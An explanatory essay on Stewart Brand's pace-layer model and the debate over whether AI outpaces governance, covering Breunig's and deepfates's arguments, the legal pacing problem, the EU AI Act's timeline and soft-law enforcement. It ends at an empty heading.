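# Stewart Brand's pace layers and the gap between AI and governance

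## Brand's six layers and how they are meant to work

Pace layering describes a complex system as a set of layers that change at different speeds and correct one another. Stewart Brand, the American writer who edited the *Whole Earth Catalog* and co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, applied the idea to civilization in his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. His six layers, from fastest to slowest, are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance (law and political institutions), culture and nature. The speeds are relative, so governance is slow compared with commerce but fast compared with culture.

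Brand drew his diagram of six layers to explain how societies survive shocks. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used it to explain why the technology changes faster than the institutions that oversee it. Some of them argue that AI has broken the order of the layers. Legal scholars call a similar gap between technology and oversight the "pacing problem". How much the diagram can explain depends on what Brand based it on and what he claimed for it.

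### From buildings to civilization

In *Pace Layers Thinking*, a public talk at the Long Now Foundation, Saffo and Brand (2015) revisited the model's origins. "Like all good things this was stolen," Brand began, and he named the architect Frank Duffy as the source. Duffy had divided commercial buildings into four layers by how long each one lasts: the shell, the services, the scenery (partitions and dropped ceilings, which change every five to seven years) and the set (furniture, which the occupants move every few weeks or months). He thought the scheme kept designers from "solving a five-minute problem with a fifty-year solution".

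In *How Buildings Learn* (1994), Brand expanded the four layers to six, and his chapter *Shearing layers* (2017) gives a rough lifespan for each. The site outlasts generations of buildings. The structure lasts 30 to 300 years, the skin about 20, and the services, such as wiring, plumbing and lifts, 7 to 15. The space plan, or interior layout, may change every 3 years in a busy commercial building, while a very quiet home might keep its layout for 30. The "stuff", from chairs to hairbrushes, moves daily to monthly. The order from slowest to fastest is only a tendency, since the layout of a quiet home can outlast both its skin and its services.

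Brand took his account of which layers are in charge from ecology. Robert V. O'Neill and his co-authors had argued in *A Hierarchical Concept of Ecosystems* that one understands an ecosystem better by observing how fast its components change. In *How Buildings Learn* (excerpted in the Urban Design Reader, 2017), Brand illustrates the point with quick hummingbirds and flowers, slow redwood trees, and even slower redwood forests. Most interaction takes place within one level: hummingbirds respond to flowers, and neither interacts much with the redwoods. Brand also took from O'Neill the claim that slow components dominate a system's dynamics, "with the rapid components simply following along". So a building's site limits its structure, the structure limits the skin, and so on down to the furniture. When Londoners rebuilt their city after the fire of 1666, they used brick and widened the streets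 but kept the old ground plan and property lines.

The ecologist C. S. Holling added the qualification that quick processes can most influence slow ones when the whole system is undergoing major change. Brand's example of such influence is more ordinary. An office keeps replacing its electronics until the managers install a raised floor to make recabling easier, and they upgrade the air conditioning and electrical supply at the same time. O'Neill's principle gives the fast parts almost no influence, while Holling's gives them a large influence at certain times. Brand kept both principles, and much of the later uncertainty about his model comes from the difference between them.

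Brand took a few more years to extend the idea from buildings to societies. He sketched the diagram by hand in December 1996 after a conversation with the musician Brian Eno. Saffo and Brand say that the top layer was later changed from "Art" to "Fashion", and "Government" to "Governance". The physicist Freeman Dyson had already sorted human affairs by time scale. He held that people must survive on six time scales at once, with a different unit of survival on each: the individual over years, the family over decades, the tribe or nation over centuries, the culture over millennia, the species over tens of millennia, and the whole web of life over eons. Brand's finished diagram appeared in *The Clock of the Long Now* in 1999. In January 2018 the *Journal of Design and Science* republished the chapter as an essay, *Pace Layering*, which Brand describes as "a slightly edited version" of the original.

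### The six layers

Fashion, in which Brand includes art, is meant to produce "froth". People try things quickly and irresponsibly, and most of the results vanish. In the online edition of the essay, Long Now's *Pace Layering* (2025), Brand says this variety drives commerce, as with the annual model change in cars, and occasionally supplies a good idea to the slower layers, as when governments began to respond to opinion polls.

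Commerce takes up such novelties and makes money from them. Long Now's *Pace Layers framework*, the foundation's summary of the model, describes commerce's proper role as exploiting and absorbing the shocks of rapid change and passing some of the resulting wealth on to new infrastructure. Brand thinks commerce is too short-sighted to control any slower layer. He says it "easily becomes crime" without oversight or support from governance and culture, as it did in some countries after Communism fell.

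Infrastructure covers roads, sewers and communication systems. *The Pace Layers of Civilization* (Fake, 2014), a set of excerpts from Brand's 1999 chapter, includes his reason for separating it from commerce. The investment takes too long to pay back, so governments step in with guaranteed bonds or monopolies. Brand counts education and science as "intellectual infrastructure" because their yield, though very high, also arrives late.

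Governance restrains commerce, supports infrastructure, and must respect the limits set by culture and nature. The foundation's summary says that governance's job is to be slow, but that a slow government can still be innovative and responsive. Long Now's *Governance*, a short entry on this layer alone, says that ignoring fast-moving changes is bad governance. Neither text explains how to tell when governance is too slow.

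Culture moves at the pace of language and religion, while pop culture belongs with fashion in this scheme. In language, slang changes by the year and sits near the top of the diagram, whereas core words can last for millennia and sit near the bottom. Nature, the slowest layer, comprises climate, geology and ecosystems. It usually changes slowly, but Brand warns that greenhouse gases and mass extinction disturb it at its own scale and may set off uncontrollable changes.

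Technology is not one of the six layers. According to one listener's notes on the 2015 talk, *Stewart Brand and Paul Saffo at the Interval* (2015), Brand at first gave it a layer but dropped it when he realized that technology runs through all six. His essay doesn't mention AI, and the diagram has no obvious place for it, so anyone who applies the model to AI first has to decide which layer each part belongs to. For example, a craze for AI-generated pictures, a chatbot subscription and a data centre would belong to three different layers.

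### How the layers act on one another

Brand summarizes the mechanism this way: "Fast learns, slow remembers. Fast proposes, slow disposes." A fast layer makes many small trials. Most fail without harming anything larger, so the fast layer absorbs shocks first while the slower layers keep working as usual. The next slower layer adopts a few of the trials that survive. Once an innovation is established in a slow layer, it lasts and helps set the limits for later trials in the fast layers.

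Brand's example in the 2015 talk was the hula hoop. It caught on in the same summer as jogging, but only jogging spread beyond the fashion layer. Another audience member recounts in *Stewart Brand and the Pace Layer Model* that jogging gave rise to new industries, and then to jogging paths that cities included in their plans.

The essay's fullest illustration is a coniferous forest. A needle changes within a year, the crown of a tree over several years, a patch of trees over many decades, a stand over a couple of centuries, the whole forest over a thousand years, and the biome, the broad regional type of ecosystem, over ten thousand. On average, each level changes about six times more slowly than the one before it. The crown limits what a needle can do, the patch and stand limit the crown, and the forest and biome limit the patch and stand. Change also spreads from individual trees to the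 forest. As trees cope with crowding, parasites and bad weather, some lineages do better than others, and their traits spread over many generations. Now and then a fire or disease disrupts several levels at once, occasionally even the biome.

The forest example works well for ecology, but it fits civilization less well than Brand implies. A needle is physically part of a crown, and a crown is part of a stand, so it is easy to see why the larger thing constrains the smaller. Commerce is not physically part of infrastructure, and infrastructure is not physically part of governance. In a society, people have to create the constraints. A legislature constrains a company by passing laws and enforcing them, and it can fail to do either.

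It is also unclear how far each layer acts only on its neighbours. Brand writes that every layer responds to the layers closest to it, which already allows more interaction between layers than O'Neill's example of hummingbirds and redwoods. Paul Saffo, the forecaster who shared the stage with Brand in 2015, gave an example of a shock that spread from the slowest layer to one of the fastest within a year or so. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906, an abrupt movement in the nature layer, opened the way to remaking the city's infrastructure, and the cost of rebuilding helped bring on the financial panic of 1907.

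Holling later described in much more detail how the levels interact. In 2002, he and Lance Gunderson set out a theory called panarchy, in which each level of a system goes through its own cycle of growth, conservation, release and reorganization. *Introducing adaptive waves as a concept to inform mental models of resilience* describes the two kinds of link between levels. In "revolt", small, fast events cascade into larger and slower cycles. In "remember", a larger, slower system in its conservation phase provides what a damaged one needs for its renewal. Revolt is close to the "occasional revolution" that Brand allows the fast layers, and remember is close to his "slow remembers".

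Panarchy, unlike Brand's model, states conditions that an ecologist can check. *Resilient Biodiversity Conservation* says that *revolt* is especially likely where adjacent areas are connected and resemble each other in species and stage of growth, and that recovery depends on an inflow from intact communities elsewhere. Brand says that fast layers sometimes overturn slow ones but doesn't specify when this happens.

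### Failure and health

Brand describes several ways societies have got the relation between the layers wrong. If governance and culture let commerce push nature at a commercial pace, he writes, a society loses its forests, fisheries and aquifers. He says sudden changes of governance produce catastrophe, citing the French and Russian revolutions. The Soviet government ignored the constraints of culture and nature beneath it, and forced commerce and art above it to run at the pace of a five-year plan. Brand argues that this cut the Soviet Union off from support from below and innovation from above, and that "it was doomed".

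Brand had made a smaller version of the Soviet argument in *How Buildings Learn*. He wrote that between 1945 and 1990 the state owned all the buildings in the command economies of Eastern Europe, tenants had no stake in maintaining or altering them, and the result paralysed culture and the economy for decades. This version is more persuasive because it includes a mechanism: people do not look after what they have no stake in. His remark about the two revolutions includes no mechanism. He does not separate the effects of their speed from those of the war, hunger and debt that surrounded them, or compare them with a sudden change that turned out well.

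In all these cases Brand is prescribing as well as describing. He describes how systems work when he says that layers change at different rates and that slow ones limit fast ones. When he says that each layer "must respect the different pace of the others", he is making a claim about how people ought to run those systems. The diagram's caption shows how easily description turns into prescription. In its 1999 form, which Saffo and Brand reproduce, it begins "The order of civilization", but in the 2018 essay it begins "The order of a healthy civilization". Meanwhile the sentence about letting each level keep its own pace changed from "a healthy society" in 1999 to "a durable society" in 2018. Brand seems to treat the two adjectives as interchangeable, but they mean different things. Historians can establish how long a society lasted, but whether it was healthy is a judgement, and an empire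 may last for centuries by means that few people would want to copy.

The distinction matters most for his reassurance at the end of the chapter. He writes that people should not deplore fast technology and slow government, because "that's their job". They also need not fear that a runaway feedback loop such as the Singularity, the supposed point at which technological change accelerates beyond control, will crash the whole system, because the layers can usually isolate and absorb such a disruption. Brand (2024) keeps to this view in *Elements of a Durable Civilization*, which lists AI with overpopulation and nuclear war among fears that are mostly serious but that people exaggerate when they declare them certain to end civilization. He argues that global civilization is robust because it is complex. But governments can be slow without slowness being their job, and civilization's survival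 so far does not show that its layers will absorb the next shock.

### A diagram without data

When someone at the 2015 talk asked whether the layers were spaced logarithmically, Brand answered that the diagram was "data free". He had earlier given lifespans in years for the six layers of a building, but his civilization diagram has no scale. He says that fashion changes weekly and culture over decades or centuries, but he gives no timescales for commerce, infrastructure or governance, the three layers that matter most in arguments about regulation.

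The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, in *Pace Layers*, calls the idea "basically a form of Californian mysticism", neither scientific nor falsifiable, and says nobody can quantify it. He insists that fashion can never be slower than commerce but admits he cannot explain why.

Sterling's own use of the model supports the complaint, because he orders the layers differently from Brand. Brand places governance below infrastructure, as the slower layer. Sterling places infrastructure below governance, arguing that it outlasts electoral cycles, as in Russia, where Communist officials, privatizing moguls and Putin's circle have all sold oil through the same installations. Both orders sound reasonable. Which is right depends on whether governance means a cabinet or a constitution, and on how one measures change in either, and the model has no rule for deciding these questions. Brand's remark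 that "all durable dynamic systems have this sort of structure" is hard to refute with a counterexample for a similar reason. Without a rule for identifying a layer, a determined reader can find layers in anything that has lasted.

Sterling uses the model anyway, "because it works so well", by which he means that it gives him good questions. When he looks at an invention, he asks whether nature permits it, whether the pope hates it, whether a rival structure already blocks it, whether it is illegal and how easily a government could regulate it, and who will make and sell it. Brand closed the 2015 talk with a similar exercise. He asked the audience to choose a global problem and say which layer it came from, which layer it affected most and which was most likely to produce a solution, and then to estimate how long the problem took to emerge and how long it would take to resolve. The next wave's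 *Pace Layers as a sense-making device*, a blog post on using the model in workshops, says it has "little theoretical basis" but reports that people find it useful.

This is a fair defence. A checklist does not have to predict anything, and one that makes an engineer think about law and custom is useful. But anyone who defends the model this way can no longer use it as evidence. If a legislature stands firm against a new industry, the slow layer has constrained the fast one, and if it gives way, the fast layer has brought about one of its occasional revolutions. The model can explain either result afterwards but gives no reason to expect one over the other beforehand. Its defender must also give up Brand's reassurance that the layers usually absorb a disruption. That is a prediction, and a list of questions cannot support it or the opposite prediction, that a fast enough technology will overwhelm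 the layers.

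## The view that AI has upset the order of the layers

The technology writer Drew Breunig argues in *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (July 2026) that AI has thrown Brand's layers out of balance. Writing after ten days of AI conferences, he sorts the industry into fourteen layers by how fast each one changes.

Prompts, the instructions that people give a model, are at the top and change within days. Skills and tools come next, then apps and the software "harnesses" that let a model work through a long task, then synthetic data (training material that models generate), then the models themselves. Data from hired experts, training methods, chip design and the organizations that adopt AI are in the middle of the chart. Governance and safety come tenth, just ahead of universities. Chip factories and data centres are twelfth, and energy production is thirteenth. "Organic" data, the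 ordinary writing and pictures that people make for their own purposes, is the slowest layer and builds up over decades.

### Money and missing feedback

Breunig thinks friction between neighbouring layers is useful as long as their speeds stay in balance, because it slows the upper layer a little and speeds up the lower one. In his view, heavy investment has upset that balance by making some lower layers move much faster than usual. He thinks a data centre would normally take decades from proposal to completion, but developers now finish one in years. It arrives before the organizations, governments and universities around it have adjusted, and it needs electricity from power stations that take longer to build. He traces much of the public anger at AI to this mismatch.

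His account of the cause is plausible, but his starting figure of "decades" is doubtful. He gives no source for it, and it seems long for a kind of building that companies were putting up in a few years well before the AI boom. If the usual time is shorter, investors have sped up construction by less than he supposes.

Breunig also thinks the fast layers have lost the support of the slow ones. What developers learn from prompts, tools and apps quickly shapes new models and training methods. Below training methods, the exchange almost stops because the layers there are so much slower. Organizations and universities still move at their old pace, so they can't give the fast layers the feedback they normally would. As a result, a visitor to an engineering conference leaves believing that everyone is automating whole companies, while people outside the San Francisco area wonder why anyone needs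 the data centres.

Breunig's view is an impression from ten days of conferences. *Positive AI*, a 2024 paper by the design researchers van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, had already described a narrower case that is easier to check. It lists "pace layers" among the obstacles to building AI that improves people's wellbeing, because wellbeing changes slowly while developers optimize their systems in fast cycles. A video service, for instance, can find out within days whether a new way of recommending films keeps people watching, but it might take a year to find out whether it makes them happier. By then the service will have changed its recommendations many times, and nobody will be able to tell which version helped or harmed people. Developers therefore end up relying on whatever they can measure quickly. This explains how a fast layer can go wrong without anyone intending it, which Breunig's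 version does not.

He also treats "organizations adopting AI" as a single layer moving at a single speed. In *Pace Layering as a Metaphor for Organizing* (2025, first published in 2022), the management scholars Beane and Leonardi divide an organization into six layers: field, strategy, symbols, infrastructure, structure and tools. A firm can therefore replace its tools in a month and keep its strategy for years. Beane and Leonardi start with how intelligent technologies change organizing and work from there to jobs, whereas most research starts from new kinds of work and then guesses at the organizations that will result. They argue that managing the friction between the layers takes new forms of coordination work. On this view, whether a mismatch in speed does damage depends partly on whether anyone is doing that work.

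Breunig's best evidence that AI has upset the order of the layers may be at the bottom of his chart, though he doesn't present it that way. Developers have nearly exhausted the organic data. "We're not going to get another internet," he writes, and he credits the progress of the previous eighteen months to synthetic data and data from hired experts. By Brand's rule that slow layers constrain fast ones, the shortage should have held the models back, but the companies found quicker substitutes. They may have only partly escaped the constraint, since the experts and the models both learned much of what they know from older human writing. Still, this is a definite case of a fast layer getting around a slow one, and it is clearer than any in the conference notes.

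### Which is slower, the data centre or the law?

Breunig ranks governance as faster than data centres. This matches Sterling's order but reverses Brand's, in which infrastructure is faster than governance. Breunig also groups organizations, governance and universities as the "culture" above the data centres, although Brand puts culture below both infrastructure and governance.

Whether AI has upset the order of the layers depends on which order is used. Suppose a company finishes a data centre before the legislature has passed any law about it. On Breunig's chart, infrastructure is a slower layer than governance, so the order has been upset. On Brand's diagram, infrastructure normally changes sooner than law, so this is not unusual.

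Perhaps they are ranking different things. "Governance and safety" in a chart of the AI industry may include standards and companies' internal rules, which a committee can rewrite in a few months, while Brand's governance covers whole political systems. A data centre is also much smaller than a national grid. But if the order depends on which rules and infrastructure are being ranked, it is not a general order of civilization. "AI has upset the order" then has to mean that AI has disturbed the usual speeds of a particular set of institutions. Showing that would require measuring those usual speeds first, which neither Breunig nor Brand has done.

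Part of Breunig's complaint does not depend on how the layers are ranked. A data centre that is ready before its power supply is a problem regardless, and an engineer can check for it by comparing the construction schedules of the two.

### Speeding up every layer at once

In *Attention is All You Need*, published by Long Now in October 2026, a writer who uses the name deepfates (2026) makes a larger claim, that AI will not percolate through society as earlier technologies did. Deepfates argues that AI speaks human languages, navigates computers and bureaucracies, and can share attention with people and coordinate what they do. Society runs on these activities, so the arrival of AI "accelerates all the pace layers at once".

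This claim conflicts with Breunig's, though people sometimes confuse the two. Suppose companies release a new generation of products every year and a legislature revises the law every five years. Each revision then has five generations of products to learn from. If AI doubles the speed of both, products change every six months and the law every two and a half years, so each revision still has five generations to learn from. The ratio stays the same, which preserves the arrangement that Brand thinks keeps a society stable. Now suppose AI speeds up only the companies, to a new generation every two months. The legislature then has thirty generations to deal with at each revision. Breunig's worry applies only when some layers speed up more than others, as in this case.

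deepfates does not say that the acceleration is equal, and it could hardly be. Nature is one of the six layers, and no chatbot will hurry the geology. But once the acceleration is unequal, everything depends on which layers gain most, and deepfates gives no rates for any of them. Even a perfectly equal acceleration of the human layers would matter to the people living in them, because a childhood would still last as long as it does now. Brand's proportions would be intact, and a voter would live through twice as many upheavals.

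### One chatbot in five layers

It is hard to tell whether AI is changing faster than a layer without knowing which layer AI is in. deepfates's main story is a good test case. In 2025, deepfates and some friends held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that its maker, Anthropic, had just retired.

The chatbot was a fad, and its funeral, which drew a crowd in second-hand black costumes, was partly a prank in the local tradition of the 1967 mock funeral for the hippie. It was also a product, and the mourners were mourning what deepfates calls a "product decision". It was a utility in that a third party was still running the model, and the organizers planned to have it listen to the eulogies and then answer them, until a power surge put out the lights. The chatbot carried culture too. deepfates describes such models as a compressed library made from nearly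 everything people have written down, and the mourners talked about a mind they had met.

The warehouse example involved every layer except government, but a benefits office could have been using the same model to draft its decisions. The model would then have been a tool of governance, and its retirement would have forced officials to choose a replacement, test it and perhaps explain to claimants why similar cases had come out differently. The office would have had to do this at the pace of public administration, even though the company could withdraw the model on its own schedule.

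So the same chatbot belongs to five layers, and its parts age at very different rates. The company replaces the model within a year or two, the data centre lasts much longer, and some of the writing in the library is centuries old. Brand left technology in general out of the six layers for much the same reason. The claim that AI moves faster than governance is true of new models, but much less obviously true of the buildings that house them or the habits of the people who use them.

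### More to govern

Of the five roles, the utility may be the hardest for governments to deal with. In *The Infrastructure Shock*, the web technologist Robin Berjon defines infrastructure as shared means to many ends. Because people share it, someone has to coordinate it, and because nobody can foresee all its uses, a regulator can't write the rules once and leave. As an example of governance, Berjon describes how somebody comes in to a water treatment plant every day of the year to check bacterial plates for pathogens and prepare the next day's set.

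He argues that older infrastructure mostly grew gradually, which gave its institutions time to grow with it. Digital infrastructure grew too quickly for its institutions to keep up. Computers are flexible, and the internet lets users invent new services without waiting for network operators, so search, maps, app stores, chat and much else became essential within a few decades. Governments did not have enough institutions to look after all these services. Most tried to regulate from a distance, and technology companies took over the daily governing.

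Berjon doesn't mention Brand, and he is writing about digital services in general, not AI. His argument concerns quantity as well as speed, since a government could pass laws as quickly as it ever did and still fall behind if it had many more things to govern. A general-purpose chatbot closely fits his definition of infrastructure because millions of people share it and use it for purposes its makers didn't plan. If he is right, faster legislation alone would not close the gap. He wants states to help set up an "institution factory" that would produce governing bodies for each important part of the digital world.

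However, he asserts more than he proves. He says that infrastructure without governance almost always collapses, yet most of the services he lists work well enough for people to depend on them every day. He would answer that the companies are governing them, though badly and in their own interest. That is a serious charge, but it is about who governs and for whose benefit. It does not show that the governing is too slow, since a company that rewrites its app store rules overnight is, if anything, governing at the speed of commerce.

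### Does AI skip layers?

Brand's rule is that each layer mainly affects the layers next to it. AI would break this rule if, for example, it changed culture without first changing infrastructure or governance, and deepfates's remark about percolation suggests something like this.

The most obvious examples of AI upsetting the order of the layers don't hold up. When pupils get ChatGPT to do their homework, a commercial product enters education, which Brand counts as intellectual infrastructure, the layer next to commerce. Investment in data centres moves from commerce to infrastructure and then into arguments about governance, one layer at a time. The funeral connected a product with mourning, which is deep in the culture layer, but one half-joking evening belongs in the fashion layer until people make a custom of it.

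Ordinary talk is a better candidate. If millions of people picked up a chatbot's turns of phrase, or began confiding in it before turning to friends, a product would be changing language and friendship directly. This may already be happening, but Breunig, deepfates and the others offer no evidence that it is. A researcher would need to find a lasting change in how people speak or live, trace it to the chatbot, and rule out the slower route through schools and law. Even then, AI would not be the first exception, because in Saffo's example of the 1906 earthquake, the shock went from nature to infrastructure and then to commerce without first passing through culture or governance. Layer-skipping by AI would therefore be stronger evidence against Brand's rule than evidence that AI is unprecedented.

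### What Brand says about AI

Brand has not said that AI has upset the order of the layers. He discussed AI in several 2026 interviews promoting his book on maintenance, and he mostly sounded cheerful about it. In January, on Mindscape's *Stewart Brand on Maintenance as an Organizing Principle* (2026), he called AIs "incredibly useful" for the most part and repeated his old prediction that people will spend most of their time arguing with robots. He thinks the arguing is good for them, because a user who has to explain to a machine that it answered the wrong question learns something about the question.

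Brand came closest to applying his own model to AI in April, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley’s Favorite Prophet, on Life’s Most Important Principle* (2026). He said AI is introducing new kinds of pace layers because computers think so much faster than brains do, and he compared people dealing with AI to redwoods trying to communicate with a hummingbird. "We can engineer at these levels more than we can understand," he added, and he hopes specialists will speak up about what is going on inside the machines.

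AI could add a faster layer above fashion without changing the order of the existing six. But Brand's comparison with a bird and redwoods is less comforting in the interview than it was in *How Buildings Learn*. In the book, the slow redwoods stood for the parts of a system that dominate the rest. In the interview, the redwood can't pay much attention to what is moving in its branches, and a slow layer that can't follow a fast one will have trouble correcting it.

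Brand expects people to correct AI anyway. In February 2026, he said on EconTalk that AI is here to stay, like the personal computer and the internet. He expects it to fail in small ways, which is how research works, and in big ways, which is how societies decide how to manage it. He expects some of the failures to be frightening, and compares them with those of poison gas, machine guns and nuclear weapons. He advises embracing a new technology and fixing its faults as they appear, because the faults people imagine beforehand are usually not the ones that occur.

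This is the same idea as "fast proposes, slow disposes", although he did not mention pace layers in that part of the conversation. It is sensible advice for any failure that a society can survive and learn from. But nuclear weapons are an awkward example for him, because governments negotiated limits on their arsenals largely to prevent a nuclear war between the superpowers, which had never happened.

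## The pacing problem in law and how it differs from Brand's model

Brand's advice to fix a technology's faults as they appear assumes that somebody can fix them in time. Many legal scholars doubt that the law can. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) argue that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts stay slow or become slower. They call this the pacing problem.

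Scholars described the pacing problem before it had that name. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn used "cultural lag" for the period in which customs and institutions have not yet adjusted to new material conditions. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma: while a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. Ogburn's idea suggests that institutions should adapt faster, but under Collingridge's dilemma, legislators who act sooner also act on less knowledge.

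### Why the law is slow

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives the book's main evidence. To show the speed of technology, he points to computer chips, whose transistor count doubled about every two years, and to the cost of reading DNA, which fell 100,000-fold in a decade. He also cites Monsanto's estimate, taken from Brand's *The Clock of the Long Now*, that the ability to use genetic information doubles every one to two years. His broadest measure, patent applications worldwide, grew by under 5 per cent a year between 1995 and 2005, so the acceleration is far from uniform.

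He gives two causes for the law's slowness. One is that legislators write statutes as if knowledge won't change. In 1990 the US Congress set escalating requirements for states with polluted air and tied them to the existing limit for ozone, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and the agency and the courts had to resolve the problem.

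The other cause is that the institutions are slowing down. Legislatures have time for only a few issues, often act only after a crisis, and may not return to a subject for decades. Agencies must produce more and more analysis for a rule to survive a court challenge, a problem lawyers call "ossification", and some have largely stopped making rules. Courts follow precedent, and a case can take years. When a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct in 2001, the judges complained that the events were six years old, "an eternity in the computer industry".

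Marchant shows convincingly that the law is slow. He has less evidence that it is getting slower, and he concedes that scholars dispute how far rulemaking has ossified. He also relies on many remarks by experts in nanotechnology, genetics and computing that the law has fallen behind their field. These experts will notice a statute that fails to cover their work, but they have little reason to mention statutes that work.

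### What is growing?

In the book's foreword, the philosopher Peter French writes that if society allows the lag between technology and the law to increase, "it will grow exponentially" until law and ethics become irrelevant. A short illustrative calculation, made for this reference, can test the claim.

Let x be the level of a technology and y the level that the law has caught up with. Suppose lawmakers respond to the gap, so that the law moves faster the further behind it is:

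dy/dt = (x − y)/τ

Here τ is the law's response time, say 5 years. If x doubles every year, its growth rate g is ln 2, or about 0.69. After a while y grows at the same rate as x and stays at a fixed fraction k of it. Putting y = kx into the equation gives k = 1/(1 + gτ), which is 1/4.47, or about 22 per cent. The technology was at 22 per cent of its present level about 2.2 years ago, so the law is about 2.2 years behind.

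The law stays 2.2 years behind technology for as long as the doubling continues, but the gap in level doubles every year. If technology stands at 100, the law is at 22 and the gap is 78. A year later the figures are 200, 45 and 155.

The gap can widen by one measure and narrow by the other. If the technology doubles every six months instead of every year, the law falls to 13 per cent of the technology's level but is only 1.5 years behind. If the technology still doubles every year but the law's response time rises to 10 years, the law also falls to 13 per cent, and the delay lengthens to 3 years. Marchant's claim that institutions are slowing down matters a good deal, because in this model a slower law lengthens the delay, while a faster technology shortens it.

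The assumption that lawmakers respond to the gap is optimistic. But even if they did nothing, the law would fall behind by one year every year, and it could fall behind faster only if they repealed existing laws. French's lag time therefore can't keep growing exponentially. His fear makes more sense as a claim about level rather than time, but the model has a weakness there, because nobody knows how to measure x or y. Some laws, such as a ban on fraud, also don't need revising each time the technology improves.

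### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a good test because a new technology appeared halfway through lawmakers' work on it. The European Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. Tekla Emborg pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems built for specific purposes. Then came ChatGPT, which had no specific purpose and reached 100 million users in two months. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). Negotiators were still arguing over the most advanced models in the final weeks.

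The later dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes made in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
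| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The makers of general-purpose models thus had no duties under the Act until 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Makers of the most advanced models have substantial duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. This part of the Act's history fits the pacing problem well.

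The postponements fit the pacing problem less well. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the European Union's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps police judge whether someone will reoffend, by 12 to 16 months. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The delay arose because the people who had to make the rules workable missed their deadlines, not because new technology had overtaken the rules.

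The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act regulates too much and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, so she would have objected even if everyone had met their deadlines. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels merely bought itself time. If she is right, the Act will still have the same faults in December 2027.

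### Soft law and its enforcement

A society could in principle close the gap by slowing the technology or by speeding up the law. Marchant thought the first highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value, so the 2011 book concentrates on the law. However, a 2026 plan for frontier AI and several bills pending in the US Congress would try to slow the technology.

Its contributors describe the limits of some of the proposals. A sunset clause makes a statute expire on a set date so that legislators must review it, but they often renew it without much thought. "Direct final rulemaking" lets an agency issue a rule without the usual round of public comment. The agency must withdraw the rule if anyone objects, so the procedure suits minor corrections and is of little use for anything contentious.

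Others prefer to rely less on statutes and formal rules. Thierer's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022) argues that Congress has handed most of its work to agencies that are also overwhelmed, and that soft law is already filling the gap. Soft law means standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations but can't be directly enforced by a government. People can write and revise it quickly, and it can apply across borders.

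Marchant came to the same view. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he reports that he and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and checked each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept. The more effective ones had legitimacy and some indirect means of enforcement. Leading journals, for example, will publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and courts can hold it liable for the damage.

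This may not carry over well to AI. A company doesn't need a journal's acceptance to sell a chatbot, and Marchant admits that companies are harder to persuade when a guideline would reduce their profits, as a rule against manipulating users might. He thinks guidelines for self-driving cars can work because manufacturers want to avoid formal regulation. But the threat of regulation depends on a legislature that could plausibly act, and the case for soft law starts from the fact that legislatures often don't. Marchant answers that waiting for binding law is worse. He writes that in 2021 the United States still had no binding law for nanotechnology, 15 years after some people insisted that only such a law could govern it.

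### The case against hurrying

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it." His reasons are that legislators can't know where a technology is going, that the largest companies will shape whatever rules legislators write, and that agencies will struggle to revise those rules. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it didn't have the means to comply.

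His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to target hackers who broke into government systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The statute made it an offence to exceed one's "authorized access". Once computers were common in offices, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email against office policy had committed a federal crime, and employers could sue on the same basis. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons.

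This is good evidence that a careless statute can do harm for decades, but weaker evidence against trying to make law keep up with technology. The statute became more dangerous because its wording stayed the same while computers spread, which is the same fault Marchant finds in the ozone rules. The courts provided the remedy, as Dickinson would wish, but they took a quarter of a century to do it.

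He would rely mostly on general law. He writes that fraud is still fraud, and that existing law on defamation, liability and consumer protection can deal with chatbots and deepfakes. It probably can when a victim knows what happened and can afford to sue. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for the AI Act's duty to look for systemic risks beforehand.

### "Law lag" as a misleading story

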